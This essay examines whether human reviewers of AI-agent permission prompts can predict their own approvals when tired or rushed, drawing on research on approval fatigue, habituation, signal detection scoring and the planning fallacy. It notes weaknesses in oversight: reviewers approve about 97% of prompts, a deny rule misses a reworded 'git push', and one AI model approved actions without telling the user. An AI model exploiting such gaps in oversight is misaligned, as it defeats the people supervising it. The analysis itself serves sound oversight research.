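# Whether human reviewers can predict their own approvals under fatigue and time pressure

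## What reviewers of AI agents decide, and how a forecast of their decisions is scored

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, a program that produces text and code, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. These actions may include editing files, running commands, searching the web or sending email. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for systems that combine a language model with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) puts more weight on planning. It defines a "software agent" as one that works out its own steps towards a user's goal, which excludes tools that only complete lines of code.

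An AI agent can mistakenly delete files or send private data to strangers before anyone has looked at its work. Many products therefore make the agent stop before certain actions and ask a person to allow or refuse each one. This request is a permission prompt, and the person who answers it is the reviewer, who may be the agent's user, an employee or a paid tester.

A developer who leaves an agent running through a long afternoon counts on refusing its bad requests when they come, and a company that lists human approval among its safeguards counts on its reviewers to do the same. Both are predicting how someone will act in a particular condition, usually without writing the prediction down. Nobody appears to have directly tested how accurate such predictions are when the reviewer is tired or rushed, by having reviewers predict their own approvals of agent actions and then comparing those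 predictions with what they approve in that state. Most of the evidence comes from related research, which is easy to misread without a few distinctions and some arithmetic.

### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, illustrates its documentation with a typical prompt. Under the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) stand a short description, "Run the test suite", then the command itself, `npm test`, and a notice that the command requires approval. The reviewer has four options:

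- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`;
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a classifier (software that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block) reviews actions in the person's place;
- no.

The first option applies to one action. The second writes a rule that, for a shell command, also applies in later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar choice for users of the company's Codex agent, who can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. An "approval" in a log can therefore mean permission for one test run or a standing permission, and a forecast about approvals has to specify which.

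Settings also determine which actions reach the reviewer. Claude Code runs many read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permissions policy covered. In the Claude chatbot, under a setting labelled "Needs approval", an AI model sometimes approved actions without notifying the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, the reviewer mainly sees escalations, which are actions that software passes to a human instead of deciding itself. These are presumably harder to judge than the earlier mix, which included many test runs, so an approval rate from one product or month may not hold for another.

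Answering prompts is only one part of supervising an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight to include every mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and sorted what the developers did into four forms of oversight.

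*A priori control* means limits the developer sets beforehand, such as standing instructions or a list of things the agent may never delete. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the limits in Codex as a sandbox (a fenced-off part of the computer, typically the current project folder, with the network switched off by default) and a policy on when the agent must stop and ask. In *co-planning*, developer and agent draft the plan together and cut the task into pieces small enough to check. *Real-time monitoring* is watching the agent at work, which the developers said they rarely did. *Post hoc review*, the form they talked about most, is reading and testing the finished result. The authors acknowledge that this division partly follows the interviewers' questions about what people did before, during and after a run.

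*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) divides the same work into seven stages. One is waiting, when developers supervise other agents or do something unrelated. A permission prompt that arrives during this stage interrupts a reviewer who is paying attention to something else. People review plans under different conditions and seem to behave differently when they do. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, so someone who predicts "I would push back" could be right about plans and wrong about prompts.

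### Fatigue, time pressure, arousal and habituation

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" as the point at which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The phrase now covers any decline in scrutiny as prompts accumulate, whatever the cause. The extreme case is rubber-stamping, which is approval without any examination. The word "fatigue" is a little unfortunate, since tiredness is only one of several possible causes.

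Fatigue in the narrower sense is tiredness from lack of sleep, the day's work or the reviewing itself. Some models of human–AI teams base it on the number of decisions a person has made. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), a simulated expert's performance improves at first, then declines along an S-shaped curve as the workload grows. Only the cases that the expert handles add to the workload, and the model leaves out short-term recovery. The curve is an assumption of the simulation, not a measurement of real reviewers, and it doesn't account for someone who is already exhausted at the first prompt.

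Time pressure doesn't have to build up either. A well-rested reviewer with a release due in ten minutes is under pressure from the first prompt, and the pressure ends once the deadline is gone. Emotional arousal, such as anger, fear or excitement, is a separate condition. Psychologists often group it with hunger and pain as "hot" states, in contrast to a "cold" one. A reviewer is in a calm state when rested, unhurried and not emotionally aroused, and in a strained state otherwise. People tend to make forecasts about their reviewing while calm and then have to live up to them while strained.

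Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus through repetition. The standard definition, by Rankin and colleagues, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, rules out sensory and motor fatigue as the explanation. It does not mention mental tiredness, so an observer cannot use the definition alone to tell whether a reviewer at the two-hundredth prompt is tired or used to the prompts. The general characteristics of habituation, listed in the review *Learning in Plants*, help more. Habituation comes faster when stimuli are weak or follow each other quickly, it spreads to similar stimuli, and a strong novel stimulus brings the old response back. If a redesigned prompt restores scrutiny at once in the middle of a long session, habituation is the more likely cause, although novelty may rouse a tired person as well. A rest break is a poor way to distinguish the two, because habituated responses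 also recover when the stimulus stays away for long enough.

Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) conclude in their review, *Context-Specific Habituation*, that habituation can also be specific to the setting in which it arose. A reviewer who has stopped reading prompts in a familiar terminal might therefore read them again in an unfamiliar program, though this extrapolates from research on other stimuli.

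Automation bias can occur without strain or repetition. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition: the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. A reviewer who reads "Run the test suite" and skips the command underneath risks a commission error.

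Wrong AI suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was fake and its error rate was deliberately high, so the results measure deference to supposed machine advice, not the performance of any product. But a reviewer who expects to be careless only when exhausted would have no reason to expect such errors when rested.

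### A preference, a rule and a self-forecast

A reviewer might make three kinds of statement about an agent's request to delete a folder. "I want this refused" states a preference, "Refuse this always" states a rule, and "I will refuse this" is a self-forecast, a prediction of the speaker's own decision. People switch between them in conversation, and each can go wrong in a different way.

The forecast is the only one of the three that later behaviour can make false. If the reviewer approves the deletion at the end of a long day, their preference against it may still have been sincere and may not have changed. A candid reviewer can state both the preference and a forecast that conflicts with it: "I don't want the agent deleting folders, and by six o'clock I'll probably let it."

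A software rule does not depend on what the reviewer does late in the day. Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then rules that force a prompt, then allow rules, and the program enforces them whatever the language model attempts. Such a rule fails when it covers the wrong things. In Anthropic's example, a rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which performs the same push. If a reviewer instead privately resolves to "refuse this always", only the reviewer's own future conduct enforces the resolution, so it is about as reliable as the forecast that the reviewer will keep it.

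Survey answers blur the distinction between a preference, a rule and a forecast. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, 56.1% said they would never grant root access (full control of the machine), and 23.4% said they would never allow deletion. These answers are informative as preferences and may be useful as drafts for deny rules. Their accuracy as forecasts is unchecked, because the survey did not compare them with any record of what the respondents approved.

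Designers can also make the reverse inference, from behaviour to preference. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, two update their policies from the user's choices to allow or deny and give the user no way to prevent or undo the update. Their designers thereby assume that one decision applies in all future circumstances. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled wish. They also want tools to distinguish refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach, since "no" alone could mean either.

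### Scoring the decisions

In an invented example, a reviewer answers 1,000 permission prompts. Ten of the actions are dangerous and 990 are acceptable. The reviewer rejects 30 actions, only one of which is dangerous.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | 29 | 961 | 990 |

Two rates describe the performance:

- catch rate H = dangerous actions rejected ÷ all dangerous actions = 1/10 = 10%
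- false-alarm rate F = acceptable actions rejected ÷ all acceptable actions = 29/990 ≈ 2.9%

Both require somebody to have labelled the actions correctly. That can be hard, because the same deletion may be part of the assigned task in one case and overreach, an action beyond that task, in another. Ten dangerous actions are also too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval around one catch in ten runs from 0.3% to 44.5%, so it is hardly possible to distinguish a hopeless reviewer from a mediocre one with a log of this size. Researchers address both problems with seeded actions, which are harmless test items that look dangerous and are mixed in with the real prompts.

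A falling catch rate has two possible explanations. The reviewer may have become worse at telling dangerous actions from acceptable ones, or may still see the difference and have become readier to approve. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. It supposes that each action gives the reviewer some impression of danger, stronger on average for the dangerous ones, and that the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, then

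- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations; zero means that the reviewer cannot tell the actions apart. The second, c, locates the threshold. At zero the reviewer leans neither way, and a positive value means a lean towards approval. In the example d′ is about 0.61 and c about 1.59, which is weak discrimination together with a strong readiness to approve. (If the reviewer catches none of the dangerous actions, or all of them, z is infinite, and analysts usually add a small correction to the counts first.)

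Suppose a rested reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions with 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.90 and a c of 0.70. Three hours later, the catch rate is 30%. If false alarms have dropped to 0.8%, d′ is still 1.90 and c has risen to 1.47, so the reviewer can still tell dangerous actions from safe ones as well as before but objects less often. If false alarms have instead risen to 19%, c is still 0.70 and d′ has fallen to 0.34. The catch rate is the same in both cases, but in the first a reminder of what is at stake might help, while in the second the reviewer probably needs to stop working.

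Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watch for rare events, has the same ambiguity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that much of the well-known decline over long watches comes from a shift in response bias rather than a loss of sensitivity. Vigilance researchers call a shift towards fewer alarms "conservative", which is confusing here because fewer alarms from a reviewer of agents means more approvals.

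The method is hard to apply to permission prompts. *Beyond detection rate* explains that in classic vigilance tasks, a false-alarm rate that starts near zero has no room to fall, so a shift in threshold can't be distinguished from a loss of discrimination. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so their false-alarm rate can hardly exceed 3% overall, and ordinary logs will seldom be enough to tell which of the two changes has occurred.

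### Scoring the forecast

Suppose the same reviewer had predicted each decision before the session. The reviewer correctly identified the 29 acceptable actions they would reject, and also predicted rejecting all ten dangerous ones. The forecast matches the reviewer's decisions on all 990 acceptable actions (29 rejections and 961 approvals) and on the one dangerous action the reviewer rejected, for a total of 991 prompts out of 1,000, or 99.1%. The nine disagreements are all dangerous actions that the reviewer expected to reject but approved.

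Rare events always do this to simple agreement. A reviewer who had predicted "I'll approve everything" would have scored 97.0% with no insight whatever.

Forecasts that come as probabilities allow finer measures. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the actions to which he or she gives a 70% chance of rejection, about 70% end in rejection, and likewise at every other level. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart:

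Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of prompts, fᵢ is the forecast probability that the reviewer will reject prompt i, and oᵢ is 1 if the reviewer rejects it and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one that gives 50% throughout scores 0.25. Forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

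Four forecasts for the example compare as follows. For the agreement column, a probability below 50% counts as a prediction of approval.

| Forecast made beforehand | Agreement, all prompts | Brier score, all prompts | Brier score, ten dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the 29, promises to reject all ten | 99.1% | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| "I'll approve everything" | 97.0% | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| 3% chance of rejection for every prompt | 97.0% | 0.029 | 0.095 |
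| Names the 29, gives 10% to each of the ten | 99.9% | 0.0009 | 0.09 |

Over all prompts, the reviewer's confident forecast does far better than a flat 3% chance of rejection. Forecasters often express such a comparison as a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the baseline's. The reviewer's skill score is 0.69 over all prompts but about −8.5 on the ten dangerous actions, which means the flat 3% would have predicted those ten decisions much better than the reviewer did.

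A single calibration figure can also mislead. The flat 3% forecast is perfectly calibrated over the whole session, because the reviewer rejects 30 of 1,000 prompts, but it doesn't indicate which ones. The promise implies certain rejection for 39 actions, of which the reviewer rejects 30, or 77%. Among the dangerous actions, the reviewer rejects only 10%, but the combined figure makes the error look like ordinary overconfidence. A test of self-forecasts therefore has to score dangerous actions separately and include enough of them for the score to be meaningful.

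### Consistency on repeated items as a ceiling

Even an ideal forecaster will miss some decisions, because reviewers do not always answer the same prompt in the same way. Suppose that a reviewer in a given state rejects a certain action with probability p, independently each time it comes up. Two encounters then end in the same answer with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

A forecaster who knows the probability p that a reviewer will not approve gets the lowest expected Brier score by stating p. That score is p(1 − p), which equals (1 − A)/2, where A is the probability that the reviewer would give the same answer again. If p is 30%, the reviewer repeats the same answer 58% of the time, the best yes-or-no prediction ("approve") is right 70% of the time, and the lowest expected Brier score is 0.21.

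The formula (1 − A)/2 still holds when A is an average over many different actions. If a reviewer gives the same answer twice on 90% of repeated items, no forecast from the item alone can beat an expected Brier score of 0.05, and the best possible yes-or-no forecast will be right between 90% and 95% of the time. A self-forecast that is right 88% of the time is then close to the best possible, whereas for a perfectly consistent reviewer it would fall 12 percentage points short.

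Repeat consistency, like agreement, can be high simply because reviewers approve most prompts. A reviewer who rejected 3% of prompts purely at random would still match their own earlier answers 94% of the time. Consistency on dangerous items therefore has to be measured separately, by repeating those items. The reviewer discussed earlier, who stopped one dangerous action in ten, may always refuse one particular command and always approve the other nine, in which case a perfect forecast is possible. Or each of the ten may have had a 10% chance of rejection, in which case the best yes-or-no forecast is that the reviewer will approve them all. A single pass through the prompts cannot distinguish between these two cases.

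To measure the ceiling accurately, repeated cases need to be spaced apart or changed in surface detail, because reviewers who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. The reviewer must also be in the same state both times. If a reviewer refuses a command when rested in the morning but approves it when hurried in the evening, the difference may be due to fatigue and time pressure rather than random variation, and a good self-forecast would have allowed for that.

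## How well people predict their own behaviour

Psychologists have compared people's predictions about finishing theses, doing home repairs, voting and giving blood with what they later did. In most of these studies, people who said they would do something did it more often than people who said they wouldn't. But far more people expect to carry out their good intentions than do so, and a reviewer who intends to be careful is making the same kind of prediction.

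### From an intention to a forecast

Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, give the example of someone whose spouse asks whether they will have painted the living room before guests arrive next month. According to the paper, the person first estimates how likely they are to do it from how strongly they intend to now, because the intention is easier to judge. They may then adjust for possible obstacles, but usually not by enough.

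People also picture the work going to plan. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. In the 67 audible recordings, on average 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project, 7% were about the student's own past projects, mostly ones that had gone well, and 3% were about problems that might come up.

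The students did have less flattering evidence to draw on. In a classroom survey by the same researchers, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. One reason such a record carries little weight may be that people explain it away. When students accounted for a late project of their own and a late project of a friend's, independent raters judged the causes they gave for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to the occasion. (The students chose which episodes to describe, so they may have picked ones that really were exceptional.)

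The evidence is mixed on whether people mispredict their behaviour because they forget about obstacles. Poon and colleagues asked shoppers leaving a hardware store how likely they were to finish the project they had bought supplies for within 30 days. Shoppers who first rated the obstacles and competing demands they might meet gave an average forecast of 89%, against 92% for those who made the forecast first, a difference that could easily be chance. In a telephone survey about projects and leisure plans for the next three months, people who considered obstacles first were slightly more optimistic, but that difference could also be chance. In a third study, students who went through a detailed list of things that might stop them from giving blood agreed more readily than others that such things could affect them, but their forecasts were no different.

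Poon and colleagues conclude that people allow reasonably well for the obstacles they can name. But people give too much weight to their intentions, which are an unreliable guide because so many obstacles are ones nobody lists in advance. The paper cites other experiments in which drawing attention to obstacles did reduce optimism, so the question remains open.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will run to schedule even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler and colleagues first tested it on 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis. An interviewer asked each student to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit, and the course coordinator recorded when they did. The 33 students who finished before the researchers stopped counting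 had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. The students also predicted when they would submit if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished by that date.

A second study followed about 100 students who each named a school task and a private one, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. They completed 37% of the school tasks and 43% of the private ones within the time they had predicted. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy made equally optimistic forecasts, so a wish to impress the researchers probably doesn't explain the result.

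The students with external deadlines for their school tasks had an average of 12.9 days until the work was due. They expected to finish in 5.9 days on average, but took 11.0. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none), while their forecasts correlated only weakly with them (0.23). The deadlines influenced the students' behaviour far more than their forecasts allowed for. In a later study where students wrote down the deadline just before predicting, their forecasts did track it.

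### Confidence and accuracy

People mostly misjudge how uncertain their predictions about their own behaviour are. Students in the second study were, on average, 74% certain that they would finish their school task by the time they predicted, but only about half that percentage did. In the think-aloud study, participants were 84% certain and 44% finished by their predicted time.

The gap is smaller in research covering a wider range of predictions. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, summarises two 1990 papers by Lee Ross and his colleagues, one of them led by Vallone, in which people made more than 10,000 predictions about their own and others' behaviour. Confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Vallone and colleagues found that overconfidence was concentrated in predictions that went against the base rate, meaning how often an event normally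 happens. People were very often wrong in these predictions and often far too confident in them.

People who are completely certain can also be wrong. Plous describes experiments on general knowledge in which people were right 70 to 85% of the time when they reported being 100% sure. The hardware-store shoppers did about as well. Two thirds of them put the chance of finishing their project at 100%. The researchers reached 87 of this group a month later, and 74 (85%) had finished.

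Confidence also does not reliably identify the people who predict their own behaviour best. In one study by Buehler and colleagues, students who were more certain were somewhat more likely to meet their predictions, but in the next study they were not. Reviewers' confidence that they will catch mistakes may therefore be a poor basis for assigning the hardest reviews.

### Forecasts about oneself and about others

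People commonly say that they would act more generously than their peers. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, call this "both logically and statistically suspect", since a group cannot on average be more generous than itself. People might be overestimating their own generosity or underestimating everyone else's, and researchers have to observe what people do to find out which.

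*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) collects the results of several such tests from Dunning's laboratory. The last column of the table shows whether each test followed the forecasters themselves or put a separate group into the situation.

| Behaviour | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | Actual rate | Whose behaviour the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% | The forecasters' own |
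| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% | The forecasters' own |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma game | 84% | 64% | 61% | Not stated |
| Helping to pick up a spilled puzzle, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% | Other students' |
| The same, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% | Other students' |

(In a Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate.)

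The forecasts for others are closer to the truth in every row, so the error lies mainly in what people believe about themselves. But even these forecasts are too high in every row, by as much as 27 points for the puzzle.

Predicting a group's average is also a different skill from telling its members apart. In one of the voting studies, a stranger given five pieces of information about a student's view of the election was about as accurate as the student in predicting whether the student would vote, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.51. Helzer and Dunning report in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* that people's predictions about themselves correlate with later outcomes as well as their peers' predictions do, and that peers have the advantage because they avoid excess optimism. When pairs of students in that research could exchange one fact each before predicting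 the other's exam grade, they tended to share the grade they were aiming for and ask for the other's previous grade.

Outside observers can also be wrong, by overestimating how long someone will take. Buehler and colleagues had observers predict when particular students would finish a one-hour computer assignment. The students predicted 5.5 days, the observers predicted 8.5, and the students took 6.8. The observers' errors were at least as large as the students' and in the opposite direction.

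Dunning's explanation is that people understand quite well how circumstances constrain others but exempt themselves, a habit he calls "misguided exceptionalism". In a budgeting study he describes, researchers offered people savings tips and continuous monitoring of their finances. People thought the service would make almost no difference to them because their own results depended on how much they wanted to save. They expected it to raise other people's chances of keeping to a budget by 17%, and a random sample who received it improved by about 11%. A reviewer might likewise dismiss a checklist as something less careful colleagues need.

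The size of the error may depend on culture. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away many fewer sweets than they had predicted a week earlier. Children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave, on average, as many as they had predicted.

### Conduct under social pressure

An article in The Psychologist describes three studies by Balcetis and Dunning in which some students predicted how they and others would behave in a situation, and different students actually faced it. In the first study, which bears most directly on social pressure, a research assistant knocked over a box of jigsaw pieces in front of a student who was either alone or in a small group. In another, students in a good or bad mood could give part of their fee to charity. In the remaining study, students could cheat on a quiz they marked themselves, with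 or without anonymity.

People are less likely to help when others are present, since each person takes a cue from the others' hesitation. The forecasters expected this effect to lower other people's rate of helping by 22 percentage points, and the actual drop was 27. They expected no drop in their own rate.

These are mild pressures. Nobody in the puzzle study gave orders or could end a participant's career, so the results can't show how well people predict their response to a manager who wants a release approved. The results apply more directly when several people share the job of reviewing one agent. Each reviewer may sincerely expect to speak up, but then take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

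When one group forecasts and another acts, researchers can compare averages but can't score any one person's forecast. Using separate groups does, however, prevent the forecasting from changing the behaviour under study. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, telephoned students and asked whether they would register to vote, or vote, in the next few days. More of them said yes than acted in a control group that nobody had asked. But the error was "self-erasing", since people who had made the prediction went on to vote in greater numbers. If reviewers react in the same way, asking them to predict their own vigilance could make them more vigilant for a time. A test of their forecasts would therefore need a second group who make none.

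### Whether one's own record helps

Self-forecasts still have some value. The thesis students' predictions were off by three weeks on average, but predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. Forecasts also predicted completion better than ratings of intention did in both the hardware-store study and the telephone survey, although the difference in the survey could have been due to chance. People apparently know something about their chances of success beyond how much they want to succeed.

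According to *Habit and intention in everyday life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998), most psychology graduate students learn early that the frequency of past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour. *Self-Prediction* (Osberg and Shrauger, 1986) reports four studies of when people predict themselves accurately. Osberg and Shrauger sorted the information people report using into five categories, then used correlations and experiments to examine how the use of each category related to accuracy. It helped people to consider their personal base rate (how often they had done the thing before) and their own dispositions.

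Buehler and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tried to make people base their predictions on their past record. They gave 123 students the computer assignment, due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each student finished. One group only made a prediction. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group did the same, then worked out the date they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual habit, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, of how that might happen.

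| | Prediction only | Recalled the past | Recalled it and applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted time (days) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Average actual time (days) | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of error, early or late (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling past experience had almost no effect by itself. Students who applied it to their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, and twice as many of them met their predicted dates as in the group that only predicted. But their typical error was no smaller, because some now guessed too late while others still guessed too early. The researchers also could not tell whether the past record had helped or whether imagining slower progress had been enough.

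The record was of limited use here because the students remembered finishing most assignments about a day before the deadline, but finished this one much earlier. If they had relied on memory alone, their predictions would have been far too pessimistic. Past behaviour predicts well when the person remembers it correctly and the new task resembles the old ones, and neither condition is certain in ordinary life.

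People do not always get better at predicting their own results with practice. In *Unskilled and unaware in the classroom*, students' grade predictions leaned strongly towards the grades they wanted, including across four exams in a single semester. *Unrealistic Optimism in the Pursuit of Academic Success* offered students extra credit for accurate predictions over four exams and gave them feedback on their performance, but their accuracy hardly changed. Four exams may be too few for people to improve. Plous notes that weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, who regularly learn how their judgments turned out, show little or no overconfidence.

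### How far the findings have held up

The same basic error has appeared in different settings. Buehler and colleagues found it in four studies. Twenty years later, Poon and colleagues found it among adults in a Canadian region. These adults gave themselves a 67% chance of completing a project or outing within three months, but completed 31% of them. Participants over forty were no more realistic than younger ones.

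However, much of this repetition comes from a small group of researchers. Buehler is an author of both papers, and Griffin worked on the thesis study and on the 1990 papers about confidence. Most of the comparisons between self and peers come from Dunning and his collaborators. Armor and Sackett argue that it is too simple to describe people as always optimistic. The evidence for the proposed remedies is weaker than the evidence for the error itself. Paying attention to obstacles worked in some experiments and failed in others, and using one's own past made forecasts less biased but no more accurate.

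### "Would you notice a dangerous command?"

Applying these findings to permission prompts is an inference. Reviewers who sincerely say they would catch a dangerous command are probably reporting an intention. Those who take the job seriously hold that intention strongly, but because prompts arrive in the middle of other work, they have many chances to fail to act on it. Poon and colleagues expect forecasts to be most optimistic under those conditions. A reviewer who approves 97% of prompts and predicts a refusal is also forecasting a rare event, and Vallone and colleagues found confidence least trustworthy in predictions that go against the base rate.

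A reviewer can decide to read every command, just as someone can decide to paint a room, but cannot decide to recognise the harmful one. Poon and colleagues suggest that their account applies mainly to behaviour under a person's control, so the exam studies may be a closer comparison for recognition. In those studies, too, people's predictions were close to what they hoped for.

Reviewers' memories probably do little to correct their predictions. A student knows when an essay was late, but a reviewer who approves a dangerous command may never notice the mistake if it does no visible damage, and so may sincerely remember a perfect record. Counting how many seeded actions the reviewer caught last month would avoid this problem. Without such a count, asking how many of ten dangerous commands a typical colleague would catch may be more informative than asking reviewers about themselves, though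 even that estimate may be somewhat high.

This research gives no fixed number to subtract from a reviewer's prediction. The gap between forecast and behaviour was 17 percentage points for the hardware-store projects, 40 for the daffodils and about 67 for helping in a group. These were all single acts, mostly days or months away. A reviewer makes hundreds of small decisions in an afternoon, and the error for those could be larger or smaller.

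## Predicting from a calm state what one will do tired, hungry or upset

The students who mispredicted when they would finish their theses may have felt much the same when they made the forecast as when they fell behind, but a reviewer who promises at nine in the morning to read every command at six in the evening is predicting what they will do in a different state. In 1996 the economist George Loewenstein argued that people are systematically bad at such predictions. He called the error a hot-cold "empathy gap" because people seem to find it as hard to imagine themselves in another state as to understand somebody else.

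### The gap in both directions

*Thinking about Feeling*, a doctoral thesis (Nordgren, 2007), describes two versions of the error. In the cold-to-hot version, a calm person underestimates how strongly hunger, pain or fatigue will later affect what they do. In the hot-to-cold version, a person already in such a state mistakes a temporary wish for a lasting one, like a hungry diner who orders a second portion of chips and then can't finish it. A rested reviewer who expects to read everything risks the first error, while a tired reviewer who decides that the prompts are pointless and turns them off permanently risks the second.

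People in a calm state often expect their state to change. Nordgren recounts that the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who was addicted to opium, would hire porters after a night of heavy use to keep him out of the opium dens. When the craving came back, he hired other porters to scare off the first ones. Coleridge knew that he would want opium again, but he underestimated how much.

Loewenstein's explanation is that people can't recall the feeling of hunger. They can remember why they were hungry and that they had never been hungrier, but without the feeling they don't fully believe in its force. A simpler explanation is that they don't think about the future state. Nordgren went hiking in Italy with colleagues who had packed too little water, and when he called this an empathy gap, one of them replied that nobody had thought about it. The difference matters in practice because a reminder should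 be enough to help someone who just didn't think of it.

Most of the evidence concerns bodily states. In 2007 Nordgren knew of only one published study that had found the gap for an emotion, fear of embarrassment. The findings below are therefore less certain to apply to an angry or frightened reviewer than to a hungry one.

### The projection-bias model

In 2003 Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, put the idea into a formula. "Utility" is the economists' word for how much a person values an experience. Let u(c, s) be the utility of experience c to someone in state s. A person who is now in state s′ predicts the utility of c in a future state s as

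ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the bias. At 0 the prediction is accurate, and at 1 the person expects to want later exactly what they want now. In between, they predict the direction of the change correctly but underestimate its size.

In an invented example, a reviewer checks each command for 40 seconds when rested and for 8 seconds when tired. If the formula also holds for checking time and α is 0.5, the rested reviewer's forecast for a tired evening is

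0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 40 = 24 seconds

The reviewer correctly expects to speed up, but the forecast is three times the true figure. Over 200 prompts, they expect to spend 80 minutes checking and spend less than 27. A tired reviewer with the same α who predicts a rested morning also arrives at 24 seconds, which is now too low. Anyone with a forecast and a log of checking times can work backwards to the bias:

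α = (forecast − actual later value) ÷ (present value − actual later value)

The step from utility to seconds is a simplification. It is exact if the reviewer's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between their actual and preferred checking times, and at the same rate in both states. Otherwise the forecast will usually be a different number between 8 and 40 seconds.

With yes-or-no decisions, a slightly larger bias can turn a correct forecast into a wrong one. Suppose checking an unfamiliar command, rather than approving it unchecked, is worth 6 points to a reviewer when rested and −2 when tired. Let α be the size of the bias. The rested reviewer predicts that checking will be worth −2(1 − α) + 6α, or 8α − 2, when they are tired that evening. If α is 0.2, the predicted value is −0.4, and they correctly predict that they will approve the command unchecked. If α is 0.3, the predicted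 value is 0.4, and they wrongly predict that they will check. The same error occurs for every command with similar values, so a modest bias can make the forecast wrong for a whole class of prompts.

Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the formula has limits. A single α for all states would mean that people predict their thirst exactly as badly as they predict a cocaine addiction, so a value measured for hunger can't simply be applied to fatigue. The formula also allows only forecasts that get the direction of change right. Loewenstein and colleagues know of one possible exception, which is noise. People seem to expect to get used to it, but they become more irritated instead. Interruptions by permission prompts might be similar, although the paper doesn't discuss them.

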